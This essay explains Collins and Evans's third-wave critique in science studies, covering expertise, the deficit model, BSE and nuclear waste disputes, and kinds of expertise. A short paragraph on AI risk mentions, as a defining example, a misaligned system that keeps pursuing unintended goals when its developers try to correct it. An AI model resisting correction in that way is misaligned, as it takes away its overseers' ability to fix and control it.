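# The third-wave critique in science studies and the limits of lay judgement on AI risk

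## Science studies and the question of who should judge technical matters

Science studies, also called science and technology studies or STS, is the social study of how people make and use scientific knowledge and technology. Its practitioners, many of them sociologists, historians and anthropologists, spend time in laboratories, interview scientists and follow disputes through courtrooms and public inquiries. The third-wave critique comes from inside the field and concerns whose judgement should count when a government makes a decision that depends on science or technology. Two British sociologists, Harry Collins and Robert Evans, published it in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They argued that their colleagues had shown why officials should listen to people who are not certified experts, but had given no reason to stop widening the group at any point. They called this the problem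 of extension and proposed a third period, or "wave", of research to solve it. Brian Wynne and Sheila Jasanoff, two of the field's best-known scholars, replied that Collins and Evans had misunderstood what members of the public dispute and what their participation is for.

Behind the quarrel lie thirty years of research into how scientific disputes end, and two bad decades for official scientific advice in Britain.

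### How scientific disputes end

In an account they admit is simplified, Collins and Evans say that social scientists who wrote about science in the 1950s and 1960s mostly wanted to explain why it worked so well. These social scientists assumed, as the public did, that good scientific training let a person speak with authority, often on matters outside their own field. Social constructivism, which took shape in the early 1970s, broke with this view. Constructivists hold that scientists cannot settle a dispute with experiments, observations, theory and method alone, and that social processes help to settle it. For example, the outcome may depend partly on who has a reputation for careful work, or on when a community stops listening to the losing side. These processes need not involve fraud, or politics in the ordinary sense.

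A well-known argument for the view is the experimenter's regress, which Collins came upon by accident. He describes how in an interview, Fetz and Collins's *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (2018). In 1971 he was studying how laboratories learned to build a new kind of laser. Every scientist with a working laser had spent time with somebody who already had one. Scientists without that contact built devices that looked like lasers but did not work. The skill passed from person to person, and written instructions did not capture it. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge. But nobody had to argue about which lasers worked, because a working laser made its target smoke or burst into flames.

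For comparison, Collins also looked at research on gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. The American physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them, but other physicists built detectors and found nothing. Their results refuted Weber only if their detectors worked. The obvious test of a detector is whether it registers gravitational waves when they are present, but the physicists disagreed about whether there were any strong enough for such an instrument to register. Driving across Nevada at the end of his fieldwork, Collins realised that he could not tell a working detector from a broken one and thought he had ruined his doctorate, but about twenty minutes later he realised that the physicists could not tell either.

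*How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (Franklin 1999), a critic's account, describes the regress as a circle in which the correct result is the one that good apparatus gives, and good apparatus is whatever gives the correct result. Experimenters can try to escape the circle through calibration, feeding the detector an artificial signal of known strength to see whether it registers, but this helps only among people who agree that the artificial signal resembles the real one.

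Disputes do end. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, attributes the rejection of Weber's early claims partly to other people's negative results and partly to certain scientists who worked hard to build agreement on which experiments were competent. Physicists fiercely disputed about half a dozen later claims, made with more sensitive detectors, and accepted none of them. On 14 September 2015, they recorded a signal that nobody in the mainstream went on to doubt. Since then they have been able to judge a detector by whether it detects the signals it should, so the regress describes a field that has not yet settled.

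Constructivists have often sounded as if they thought nature had no influence on what scientists end up believing. Until 1981 Collins thought he was showing something of the kind, but he then concluded that nobody could prove it. He writes that he could show only that data do not settle a question in the short term, as long as some scientists are ready to argue for another reading. He kept relativism only as a rule of method: a sociologist explaining why scientists came to believe something may not answer "because it is true", since that answer ends the inquiry before it starts. The claim about the short term is much weaker than the one that made constructivism notorious, and it is compatible with thinking that scientists mostly get things right in the end. The argument about public decisions requires nothing stronger, because, as Collins and Evans put it, politics moves faster than scientists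 reach consensus.

### Ignorance as an explanation, and its failure in Britain

While sociologists studied laboratories, officials and scientists had to explain why large parts of the public opposed what they recommended. A common explanation was that the public disagreed with experts because it lacked knowledge. Critics call this assumption the deficit model. If the assumption is right, the remedy is to explain the science better.

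Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, traces the first explicit versions of the idea that ignorance explains public dissent to the opposition to nuclear power in the 1970s. Experts began to separate "objective" risk, which they calculated, from "perceived" risk, which they thought the public got wrong. They complained that people feared the routine emissions of a power station, although driving a car or riding a bicycle was more dangerous. Wynne accepts that the public is ignorant of a good deal of science, as are scientists outside their own specialities, but he rejects the inference that this ignorance explains their dissent. In European surveys of the 1990s, more than 30 per cent of people appeared to believe, wrongly, that only genetically modified tomatoes contain genes. But someone can know that all tomatoes contain genes and still not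 want modified crops, for instance because of who will own the seed.

It is less clear how many experts ever held the deficit model in its pure form. Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, found that Wynne had coined the name himself, in a draft paper for a workshop in May 1988. She also reread the Royal Society's 1985 report on the public understanding of science, which critics had often blamed for the model, and found little of it there. The Royal Society did want people to understand more science, but "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made". Another reader pointed her to a passage that comes closer, on the greater support for basic research among people who know more about it. But the critics did not invent the attitude. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science and Society* (2003) records a Westminster seminar at which the office's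 chair described the traditional view as being that the public's objections will fall away as its knowledge increases, which is exactly the view Wynne had attacked.

Two British controversies made that view hard to defend. One concerned bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease that spread through British cattle because farmers gave them feed containing animal protein. Ministers and officials believed that the risk to humans was remote and repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably passed to people. By the time of the BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000), more than 80 people, most of them young, were dead or thought to be dying. The inquiry concluded that the government had not lied, but that its campaign of reassurance, meant to prevent an alarmist over-reaction,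 was a mistake. Evidence that the risk might not be remote had been public for years, but the inquiry found that nobody had told the public that the perceived likelihood of a danger to humans had changed. Ignorance does not explain the anger that followed very well, because the people who felt betrayed had believed what officials told them.

The other controversy was about nuclear waste. In 1997 the Environment Secretary refused to let Nirex, the organisation responsible for disposal, build an underground laboratory near the Sellafield nuclear site. According to *Current Status of the United Kingdom Programme for Long-Term Radioactive Waste Management*, this halted the country's plans for deep burial. A parliamentary committee spent sixteen months considering what to do next. It accepted the specialists' case for burying the waste, and recommended wide public consultation before the government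 settled its policy. In the House of Lords (1999) debate on the committee's findings, the fertility scientist Lord Winston said that the alarm over nuclear accidents was out of all proportion to their measurable harm, and compared them with road deaths. He also said that people see nuclear risk as imposed on them rather than chosen. The first remark implies that the public overestimates the harm, but people who object to having a risk imposed on them are objecting to something that measures of harm leave out.

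These disputes, together with the one over genetically modified food, led the same committee, the House of Lords Select Committee on Science and Technology, to write *Science and Society*, published in 2000. Lord Jenkin, who chaired the inquiry, summarised the report in the House of Lords (2001). The committee had found a "crisis of trust" alongside a clear public appetite for popular science. It warned that people who seem hostile to science may be reacting to the way experts reduce a public issue to a scientific one and leave out other legitimate concerns. It wanted regulators to work in the open and scientists to listen as well as inform. An example of this approach already existed from 1999, when a panel of sixteen citizens chose and questioned witnesses on radioactive waste and wrote its own recommendations. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology recorded that many of these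 later made their way into government and industry policy.

The committee's diagnosis is close to Wynne's, but the two are not independent findings, since Wynne was one of its two specialist advisers. He was also dissatisfied with what came of it. He calls the idea that the public trusted scientists until BSE a "creation myth", and argues that after institutions had officially given up the old deficit explanation, they kept finding new deficits to blame: the public lacked trust, failed to grasp that science cannot offer zero risk, or did not appreciate the benefits. Others thought the turn to dialogue was itself the mistake. At the 2003 seminar, Bill Durodié of King's College London said that it downgraded scientific expertise, patronised the public and let the authorities deflect blame. Several attendees thought that people want their concerns taken seriously but do not especially want to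 make the decisions. By then almost everyone in British science policy favoured more public involvement, but it remained unclear what the public was supposed to be involved in.

### Four scholars and two terms

The four people in the exchange over the third wave had different research backgrounds. Collins, at Cardiff University, had spent three decades studying laser builders, gravitational-wave physicists and parapsychologists, and had also written on artificial intelligence. Evans, his colleague at Cardiff, had studied how economists make forecasts. Wynne, at Lancaster University, had trained as a materials scientist before turning to public disputes over nuclear power and other technologies, and was best known for a study of Cumbrian sheep farmers after the Chernobyl accident. Jasanoff, at Harvard, had written about the scientists who advise American regulatory agencies and about the aftermath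 of the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India.

They disagreed about technical decision-making in the public domain. Collins and Evans use this term for decisions where science or technology meets politics because the outcome visibly matters to the public. Their examples include whether to eat British beef, whether to prefer nuclear power to coal and whether to accept a quarry in one's village. A dispute among physicists over Weber's detectors, however fierce, falls outside the definition because its outcome has little effect on anyone else's life.

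Framing, the other term that a reader needs, means deciding what the issue is, which questions matter and which knowledge is relevant. In Wynne's account of the nuclear disputes, experts who said that the risk of nuclear power was small were counting human deaths from the radiation that plants routinely discharge. They left out illness short of death, damage to the environment, uranium mining, waste that stays dangerous for a very long time, the spread of plutonium and nuclear weapons, and threats to civil liberties. They also assessed a single power station, when many people were worried about how many more would follow. An opponent could therefore have good reason to object even if the experts' calculations were correct. Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, puts framing first among the matters that governments should examine when they assess a technology, and asks whether it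 is enough to study a technology's consequences without also evaluating its aims.

Specialist skill bears very differently on the two parts of such a dispute. A radiation biologist knows far more than a passer-by about what a given dose does to the body, but it is much less obvious that the biologist knows better whether the calculation should include weapons.

### AI risk

Debates about AI risk cover at least four kinds of risk. Misuse is deliberate harm, as when someone uses an AI system to break into a hospital's computers or to help make a weapon. An accident is a failure to do what users wanted, as when a diagnostic program misses tumours in patients unlike those whose scans it learned from. A misaligned system competently pursues something its developers did not intend, and may continue when they try to correct it (some writers count this as a kind of accident). Structural risk arises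 from incentives, competition or institutions rather than from a single misuse or malfunction. The usual example is a race in which each company cuts its safety testing because its rivals are cutting theirs. Specialists seem the right people to judge how likely and how bad each of these would be, but they face a difficulty much like that of Weber's critics. A developer who tests a model for dangerous behaviour and finds none has learned something only if the test would have caught it. People also disagree about which of the four deserves attention first, how much danger the benefits are worth, and whether a company may run a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Governments and companies are settling these matters before researchers have reached a consensus, as governments did with beef and nuclear waste, and they too have to decide who should judge which questions.

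## The argument for limiting who takes part in technical judgement

Collins and Evans argue that a government risks paralysis if it puts a technical decision to the widest democratic process, and popular opposition if it follows the best expert advice. In the 1960s most social scientists could have defended relying on experts by saying that scientists have special access to the truth. Thirty years of research on how scientific disputes end had made that claim much harder to make. Collins and Evans therefore ask why scientists' advice should count for more than anyone else's if nobody can show that they have such access. They call this "the pressing intellectual problem of the age", and they base their answer on skill and experience instead of truth.

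Their argument has five premises:

1. Politicians have to decide before scientists agree.
2. Certificates do not mark the boundary of expertise.
3. If "expert" is only a label that people attach to one another, nobody can tell who the experts are until the dispute is over, which is too late to help.
4. Expertise is a real skill that people acquire in a group of practitioners.
5. Politics gets into science, but this does not entitle anyone to put more of it there.

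Collins and Evans conclude that only people with relevant expertise, certified or not, should take part in the technical part of a public decision, while everybody should be able to take part in the political part.

### Two problems and three waves

Technical decisions lose public acceptance when only certified experts make them. Collins and Evans call this the problem of legitimacy, and they think their colleagues solved it, at least in theory, by showing that people without formal qualifications often know things that officials need. The solution created the problem of extension, because it gave no reason to limit who takes part.

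Collins and Evans divide the history of the field into three waves. In Wave One, the period of deference, scientists as a class had authority over the public. Wave Two, social constructivism, erased the line between the two groups. Collins and Evans complain that sociologists became so good at dissolving distinctions that they no longer dared to make any. Wave Three, the study of expertise and experience, would draw a new line between specialists and everyone else. If the question is how radioactive fallout moves through hill pasture, the specialists include both a radiation ecologist and a farmer who has grazed sheep on that hill for thirty years. A bus driver and a prize-winning astronomer are both non-specialists, who can still take part as citizens by voting and protesting.

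Collins and Evans accept the findings of Wave Two, which they helped to produce, and do not want Wave Three to discredit it as Wave Two had discredited Wave One. They compare their task to hammering a piton, a climber's metal spike, into an ice wall without shattering it. Wave Two researchers study how scientists reach a consensus, and Collins and Evans want Wave Three researchers to work out how to make decisions when scientists have not reached one.

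One referee who read the paper before publication doubted that its central problem followed from the earlier research. That research could show that people negotiate who counts as an expert, the referee said, without implying that everyone should have a say in expert decisions. Collins and Evans replied that without a criterion for expertise there is no way to exclude anybody. The referee's logic is better, because people can make sensible judgements case by case without a general criterion. American judges rule on expert witnesses this way, and in the 1990s three Supreme Court decisions encouraged them to screen these witnesses more actively before a jury hears them. But a judge has to give a reason for excluding a witness, and a sociologist who thinks that "expert" is only a label cannot provide one.

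### Deciding before scientists agree

Physicists could argue about Weber's detectors for years because nobody outside physics was waiting for the answer. A minister deciding whether people may go on eating beef cannot wait for the scientists without letting people eat it in the meantime. Few critics dispute this point, but it also seems to count against the specialists. If the science is unsettled, they do not have the answer, and it is unclear why they should take precedence over a citizen.

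Collins and Evans accept part of this. They say the public should have more weight while specialists are still in dispute than when the science is settled, both because the specialists lack answers and because officials may have asked them the wrong questions. They answer the rest by distinguishing the right decision from the best one, most clearly in a 2019 chapter. It can take half a century to find out which decision was right, they write, but officials can identify the best experts in the short term, and the best decision is one that takes those experts' advice. Similarly, a patient who follows a good doctor's advice has decided well even if the treatment fails.

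The parallel holds only if specialists who still disagree give better advice than other people would, which the 2002 paper does not measure. It also requires that officials can identify the good doctors while the doctors are calling one another incompetent.

Deciding early also affects how people see science. Most people know science from textbooks and news reports that leave out the years of argument. When they see a dispute at an early stage, as with BSE, they expect specialists to agree but find them quarrelling, changing their minds and relying on ordinary reasoning to finish their arguments. Collins and Evans, who have spent their careers describing this behaviour, agree that scientists work this way but deny that it makes anyone's opinion as good as a specialist's.

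### Certificates and the core-set

To work out who the relevant experts are, Collins and Evans begin with sciences that hardly touch the public, such as gravitational-wave physics. Each dispute there has a core-set, the small group of people whose own work bears directly on the disputed question, perhaps a dozen scientists or half a dozen laboratories. They have done the relevant experiments or worked on the relevant theories, usually for years and alongside others doing the same. Their formal qualifications are no different from those of physicists in other fields.

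Collins and Evans infer that scientists should count as ordinary citizens in public technical decisions outside their speciality: "Scientists, as scientists, have nothing special to offer". They think such scientists can even mislead, because outsiders tend to be surer of a result than the people who produced it. Collins had earlier summed up this tendency as "distance lends enchantment". Outsiders hear about a dispute through journals, colleagues and the news, all of which condense it. They also use results rather than produce them, and someone deciding whether to fund a line of research has no use for small doubts.

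This claim is too strong as stated. A statistician can spot a bad analysis in an unfamiliar field, and Collins and Evans themselves accept that someone who has mastered one science can contribute to managing another. Their argument works well against its intended target, the eminent chemist who claims authority on nuclear safety because chemists are scientists.

Collins and Evans also infer that a lack of certificates should not keep anyone out, but this inference is hasty. If core-set members hold no certificate that other physicists lack, then an ordinary physics degree is not enough to make someone a member. People may still need the degree to become one, and in gravitational-wave physics hardly anybody could do so without it. To show that certificates are unnecessary, Collins and Evans need real cases in which unqualified people knew as much about the issue as qualified scientists. They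 rely mainly on the Cumbrian sheep farmers and on AIDS activists in San Francisco.

Collins and Evans call people like the sheep farmers experience-based experts. They reject the usual name in science studies, "lay experts", partly because a layman is by definition not an expert. Their better reason is that "lay expertise" suggests expertise is spread through the whole population, when the farmers were a small group with knowledge as specialised as any physicist's. The farmers' knowledge gives no standing to people who lack their experience.

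In *Constructing Expertise*, the Dutch scholar Arie Rip (2003) objected to starting from core-sets. He wanted a broader sociology that would explain how such secluded sciences take shape and how people nurture the protected spaces in which they grow. This matters in practice because a core-set exists only where somebody has paid for the research. If nobody has funded work on a hazard, there may be no one whose work bears on it directly, and then a rule that gives the technical judgement to the core-set can't be applied. Collins and Evans had said that they began with secluded sciences because they knew them best and because such sciences are the traditional hard case, but neither reason deals with hazards that have no core-set.

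### Expertise as a label and as a skill

Constructivists already held that experts are the people whom others end up treating as experts. On this account, nobody can say who the experts in a debate were until one side has won. Referees urged this view on Collins and Evans, and one said that an observer can pick out the experts "only after the dust has settled". Collins and Evans call this the expert's regress, after the experimenter's regress.

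A minister choosing an advisory committee this week has to appoint somebody, and that choice helps determine who will count as an expert. Politicians make such choices all the time, so Collins and Evans argue that sociologists of knowledge should help them choose well, and that doing so means treating expertise as real.

The regress does not refute the view that expertise is a label, because a theory can be true and still be useless to a minister. Collins and Evans do not claim otherwise. They say that following a dispute and advising on one are different jobs, and that doing both may require some compartmentalisation. Others object to the advising. Lynch, in *Behind the Screens*, complains that it sets up science-studies scholars as a special kind of expert on how expertise works, and adds that a cynic could see this as a bid for access to policy-makers and courts. That suspicion would matter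 less if Collins and Evans were right about expertise, because they would then have something to tell policy-makers.

Their evidence that expertise is real comes partly from their own field. A sociologist who wants to study a science has to learn enough of it to talk usefully with the scientists, and may fail. Collins succeeded with gravitational waves but failed completely with amorphous semiconductors. If expertise is only a label, it is hard to see what he failed at. Sociologists who studied how laboratories copy one another's equipment had also treated skill as something real that one person may or may not pass on to another, even if they described expertise differently elsewhere.

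Collins (2018), in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, defines an expert as someone who has been socialised into a specialist community by spending long enough among its members to absorb what they know, most of which they could not write down. An advantage of this definition is that two physicists can disagree fiercely and both be experts. Anyone who defines experts as the people with more true beliefs has to know which physicist is right before calling either of them an expert, and nobody knows this during the dispute.

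The definition also allows an expert to be wrong about everything. Collins counts astrology as a speciality alongside astronomy, and says that alchemists were experts in alchemy. An astrologer may have trained for years in a skill that an outsider could not fake in front of other astrologers. So a government committee cannot exclude astrologers on the grounds that their expertise isn't real.

In the 2002 paper Collins and Evans handle this by separating two judgements. The first is which fields are relevant, and the second is who is an expert within them. They say a good deal about the second but, by their own account, almost nothing about the first, apart from what they call "groping remarks" on continuity. They suggest that the farmers' knowledge of sheep was continuous with what radiation ecologists knew, and that an astrologer's knowledge is not. But people can disagree about continuity.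 The government scientists in Cumbria were reluctant to take the farmers' advice, and scientists in that position can always say that the farmers are not experts. Collins and Evans claim the right, as sociologists of scientific knowledge, to disagree with such a verdict, but their disagreement does not settle whose view should prevail. They also accept that their views on which fields are legitimate may change as some fields gain acceptance over time and others lose it.

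The gap does little harm in the case of astrology, because few people think astrologers should take part in a nuclear inquiry. It matters more when several respectable fields bear on the same question. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, one scientist might study the stomach linings of rats while another studies the effects on a whole ecosystem. Both are specialists, but neither can use their expertise to settle whose evidence should decide the matter.

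### Politics inside science

Anatomists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh quarrelled over phrenology, the doctrine that the shape of the brain and skull reveals a person's character. The historian Steven Shapin found that the features they observed in the brain matched their positions in the city's politics. Many constructivists thought such findings weakened the case for leaving science to scientists, because political interests already influenced it.

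Collins and Evans accept Shapin's finding, but nobody thinks the anatomists should therefore have consulted Edinburgh's politicians about the structure of the brain. Similarly, if researchers found that jurors favour defendants who resemble them, nobody would tell the courts to encourage it. Collins and Evans call politics intrinsic when specialists absorb it into their work, usually without anyone noticing, and extrinsic when someone openly brings it in as a reason for a scientific conclusion. They add in a note that the distinction depends on whether scientists would willingly endorse the influence in public, rather than on whether it is visible, because what people notice varies with the times.

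Some scholars drew the opposite lesson, that if politics is in science anyway, it should be there openly. In some versions, each political standpoint would have its own science. Collins and Evans reply that people who believe this give up the right to complain about bias. Their tobacco industry example is not the best, since anyone can condemn a company for lying, whatever they think about politics in science. Their other example, from the Gulf War, is stronger. Interested parties estimated how often the Patriot missile had shot down Iraqi Scuds, and they may well have believed their own figures. To say that their interests distorted the estimates, and did not merely shape them, a critic needs some idea of improper influence.

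Collins and Evans leave room for the experience of women or of ethnic minorities where it amounts to expertise on a particular scientific question, though this would not create a separate women's physics. Women may know things relevant to such a question that nobody could learn in any other way, and those women then belong in the technical discussion as experts.

Collins and Evans move from describing science to a rule about who should judge it, and they say openly that they do not prove the rule. They prefer a society in which people with experience of a speciality judge what counts as true within it, and write that "this is the kind of society we like". The sociologist Steven Yearley, one of the referees, tested this preference with Tracey Emin's unmade bed, which the Tate Gallery in London had exhibited as art. By the same reasoning, only people with enough exposure to galleries would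 be competent to judge the bed, yet everybody feels entitled to an opinion. Collins and Evans answered that artists make art for people to experience, so viewers have a claim to judge it, whereas scientists less obviously work for an audience.

That answer is fair for neutron stars but weaker for research on food or drinking water, whose results people have to live with. Collins and Evans say themselves that their preference does not necessarily hold for science in the public domain. The preference is therefore easiest to defend where almost nobody disputes it. Few people who protest against a reactor want a vote on black holes, but they do dispute whether they should leave the reactor's safety to specialists. The phrenology case cannot settle that dispute, because the people of Edinburgh had much less to lose if the anatomists were wrong.

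### The two phases of a decision

Collins and Evans conclude by dividing a public decision into a technical phase, which people enter by expertise, and a political phase, which they enter as citizens or because they have a stake in the outcome. The word "phase" invites a misreading, in which experts first establish the facts and politicians then decide what to do. Collins and Evans mean it as a materials scientist does, for states such as ice and water that can exist side by side. The two run in parallel. If anything the political phase comes first, because the public needs a decision now and the core-set may take decades to agree. They set out the differences in a table, which has this content:

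| | Political phase | Technical phase |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of politics | Extrinsic: visible, and separate from the science | Intrinsic: mixed into the science and usually hidden |
| Basis of the right to take part | Having a stake | Merit |
| How people contribute | By survey or vote | By their own action |
| Whether a proxy can act | Yes, for example a solicitor | No |

The last two rows are related. An opinion poll can record what stakeholders want, and a solicitor can argue for it. But technical work keeps producing surprises, so the person with the skill has to be there to respond. Yet Collins and Evans also suggest that the Cumbrian farmers would have done better with a spokesperson who understood the scientists' language, and such a person looks much like a proxy. The two claims are consistent only if the spokesperson passes on what the farmers know and goes back to them whenever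 something new comes up.

To show that expertise and stake are different, Collins and Evans offer a thought experiment about the same farms, which fallout from Chernobyl contaminated in 1986. In it, a group of London financiers buys the farms as a weekend resort just before the explosion and keeps the farmers on as managers. Much of the stake passes to the financiers because they now own the sheep, but they have gained no knowledge of sheep and the farmers have lost none. The farmers therefore still belong in the core-set and the financiers do not, although the financiers have a strong claim to be heard on matters such as compensation.

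This example shows that the two entitlements can be separated, although it does not separate them completely, since the farmers would still live and work on the contaminated land and would keep a stake of their own. It also classifies people rather than questions, so it does not show whether "how much contamination is acceptable in lamb?" belongs to the technical phase or the political one.

Collins and Evans grant that separating people's expertise from their interests may be impossible in practice, but they think it is easy in analysis. When a company wants to open a quarry, local people have real expertise about what it would do to the area, and that knowledge will nearly always count against the quarry, but their interests may not. A homeowner worried about property prices also has an interest in opposing it. The distinction is clear in the case of someone who works for a weekly wage,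 who may know just as well what the quarry would spoil and still want the jobs.

Courts are a harder case for Collins and Evans. An American court deciding whether a chemical is hazardous may have to rule on whether a particular animal test was appropriate, or whether results from laboratory animals apply to humans. Although these sound like questions for the core-set, Collins and Evans put the court's ruling in the political phase because it responds to scientific uncertainty and leaves the scientists free to go on arguing. This keeps the scheme consistent, but it shows that the specialists' privilege is limited to deciding what counts as scientific knowledge. It does not extend to deciding which specialists the government will believe in the meantime, and that may be the decision that matters to people living near the chemical.

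### Was there too much participation to limit?

Near the start of their paper, Collins and Evans concede that in practice the usual problem is still legitimacy, and that the most urgent work is to stop formally qualified experts from handing down judgements in secret. Unlimited participation "might be tomorrow's" problem. They call their own problem an academic one, but they hope that a clear limit would reassure people who oppose any wider participation because they fear it would let in unreason.

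Collins and Evans themselves report evidence that supports the concession. In a British poll of March 2001, 65 per cent of people said they would generally trust scientists to tell the truth, compared with 20 per cent for government ministers. But trust fell substantially when the scientist worked for government or industry. People seem to distrust the employers of experts more than expertise itself, and Collins and Evans say that their paper deals with the trustworthiness of institutions only indirectly.

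They illustrate the opposite danger with cases in which members of the public were wrong. After scientific advisers concluded that a battery additive called AD-X2 had no significant effect, industrial and individual users lobbied so hard that the director of the US National Bureau of Standards lost his job, though he got it back after scientists protested. Citizen groups also campaigned for Laetrile, a supposed cancer cure that American regulators labelled a hoax. These cases show that a large, enthusiastic group can be wrong. They are weaker evidence against opening up decisions to the public, because in both cases people put pressure on an official body from outside and had not been invited to take part in its technical work.

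Collins and Evans also doubt that participation is good in itself. Around 2000, few people demanded a vote on interest rates. Elected governments in several countries had handed such decisions to central banks, and in Britain a committee of economists made the decisions once the targets were set. Collins and Evans ask why, if breaking up elite control is always a gain, it should stop at science. The comparison shows that democracies will accept a specialist monopoly over a narrow task. It also depends on an earlier political choice of the target and on most people accepting that target. Disputes over a technology often lack that acceptance.

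In his foreword to *The Third Wave in Science and Technology Studies* (Caudill, Conley and colleagues, 2019), Collins recalled that he and Evans had worried that the notion of expertise would disappear from their field. They expected colleagues to find their 2002 paper interesting and move on, but colleagues attacked them fiercely for bringing back technocracy, or rule by technical experts. The charge is hard to sustain from the text of the paper, which leaves the final decision with politics and gives most scientists no more say than anyone else. But Collins and Evans came to accept some of the blame. In *Politics of the Third Wave and Elective Modernism*, written with Weinel, they admit to a "political vacuum" at the heart of the 2002 paper and to having failed to discuss the institutions that mediate between science and society. The omission matters for their argument because somebody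 has to decide, while a dispute is going on, which fields are relevant and who is an expert in them, and the 2002 paper does not settle who that should be.

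## Kinds of expertise and how they are tested

Collins and Evans admit people to the technical part of a decision based on their abilities, so they need to say which ones count and how to detect them. They started from their own fieldwork. Some sociologists learn to hold conversations that the scientists they study find interesting, and occasionally one learns enough to help with the science. Collins and Evans call the ability to help contributory expertise, which means having enough skill to do a field's work and add to it. Interactional expertise is enough command of a field's language to discuss it with its practitioners without being able to practise it.

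Collins acquired interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) recounts that towards the end of the 1990s he found himself talking physics as physicists do, although he was not one. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American project to build large detectors. Drawing on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, Collins maintained that a 40-metre prototype had not taught Barish enough about noise to build $100 million machines with arms four kilometres long. Barish answered that the prototype could already measure movements of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, and that the rest was engineering. A gravitational wave stretches an arm in proportion to its length, so with the same precision, a detector with arms a hundred times longer is a hundred times more sensitive.

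A person needs to know a good deal of physics to have that argument, and more to be right in it. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, refer back to the argument when they say that people with only interactional expertise should often not exercise the power that goes with the professionals' responsibility. They also admit that they still cannot separate interactional from contributory expertise in every case. For example, a peer reviewer clearly contributes to a field but does so by commenting on other people's work, and a literary critic's entire practice is a kind of talk.

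### Managers, translators and people who judge by reputation

Project managers do not fit either category well. One gravitational-wave scientist complained to Collins that after two years the manager still did not know what detecting the waves involved. A manager replied that running the whole project was more technical than laboratory work. By the definitions so far, the manager knows no more of the science than the visiting sociologist, which Collins and Evans consider absurd. They therefore add referred expertise, which comes from having contributed to a related science. The manager cannot do the work but knows from experience what such work is like. The name comes from referred pain, such as leg pain caused by an injured back.

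Sometimes more than this general feel carries over. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) gives the example of astrophysicists who joined the gravitational-wave community before the first detection. They brought their old expertise and fitted in by learning the new field's language. Collins, Evans and Weinel therefore split referred expertise into technical referred expertise, which requires interactional expertise in the new field, and referred discrimination.

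When two groups each know part of what a decision needs, somebody has to put the parts together. Collins and Evans state four theses about this:

1. Only one of the groups needs interactional expertise in the other's field.
2. Only the group that has it can take responsibility for the combination.
3. Someone with enough interactional expertise should represent the other group, to make sure that the combination is done with integrity.
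4. A translator between two fields needs interactional expertise in both, and needs something else besides.

The first thesis relieves the less powerful group of a burden. The Cumbrian farmers did not have to learn radiation science for their knowledge to be useful, because the government's scientists could have learned from them. But the second thesis gives the scientists a good deal of control, since whoever understands both bodies of knowledge decides what to keep from each. The third is meant as a safeguard, but it leaves open who should choose the representative. One chosen by the scientists would protect the farmers much less than one chosen by the farmers.

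The "something else" in the fourth thesis separates translation from interactional expertise. Collins and Evans suppose it resembles the skill of a journalist, teacher or novelist, who can adopt another person's point of view and move between social worlds. A physicist who speaks fluently with both chemists and engineers may still be very bad at explaining either group to the other.

Discrimination means judging claims by who makes them and how, without judging the science itself, so it requires none of this fluency. People can ask whether the speaker belongs to the right networks and has made unreliable claims before. They can also ask whether the claim is consistent, and whether it is suspiciously convenient for the speaker. Collins and Evans illustrate this with cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear energy at ordinary temperatures. Most people who follow the news know that scientists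 tried it and rejected it. Martin Fleischmann, who helped to found the field, knew vastly more about it than they did and still believed in it. Newspaper readers are right to disagree with him, but they reach this judgement by knowing that mainstream scientists have stopped arguing about cold fusion. A brilliant scientist from another planet who had never seen the newspapers could not make the same judgement, because they would not know that the argument had ended.

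In this example, ordinary people judge well without technical knowledge, but they can do so only because the dispute is effectively over. Before scientists agree, newspaper readers have no consensus to recognise. Some people can judge earlier because they have dealt with a particular organisation for years, as the farmers had with the managers of the Sellafield nuclear site. Collins and Evans call this local discrimination, and it doesn't help people who live elsewhere.

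### What reading leaves out

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Collins and Evans divide specialist knowledge into five levels. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, a reader's outline of the book's scheme, lists them. The lowest is beer-mat knowledge, which consists of facts short enough to print on a beer mat. Knowing how a bishop moves, for example, is not enough to play chess. Next comes popular understanding, a grasp of what a science means, which is reliable only where the science is settled. Above it is primary source knowledge, gained by reading a field's own papers. The top two levels are interactional and contributory expertise.

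The large step on this ladder is between reading papers and talking to the people who write them. The lower three rungs require only the background understanding that everyone picks up by growing up in a society, while the upper two require tacit knowledge that circulates among specialists. Someone who has read two hundred papers on vaccines may have worked harder than someone who has spent an afternoon with immunologists, and still not know which of those papers immunologists ignore.

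Collins had tested how physicists make such choices by sending a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors (Collins and Thorne 2026, *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*). A physics professor had written it, and one recipient praised its text, equations and figures. All of them nevertheless recognised it as a fringe paper and declined to study it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's contributors mostly cited one another, and the argument was a type of attack on relativity that physicists no longer took seriously. Almost none of this information appears in the paper itself. The physicists knew they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein, as one of them remarked, but nobody has time to read every paper.

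This is good evidence that experts use social knowledge to decide what to read, but it does not show that an outsider must be misled. A careful reader could notice that nobody cites the journal, and could now find much of what the physicists knew about the author with a short search. Collins and Thorne accept that written sources might lead to similar verdicts, but they doubt that physicists would be happy to replace their sense of relevance with citation counts, which would also rule out every radical new idea at the start.

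### The Imitation Game

If interactional expertise is a command of language, conversation should reveal it. In the Imitation Game, a judge who belongs to a group questions two hidden people, one a genuine member and the other a pretender. If judges do no better than chance, the pretender has passed. Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence descends from a parlour version in which a man pretends to be a woman. Collins was running games of that sort in the late 1980s, and *Expertise Revisited I* describes his failed attempts to prove that women were better than men at identifying the male pretenders. He and Evans did not begin using the game to look for interactional expertise until 2004.

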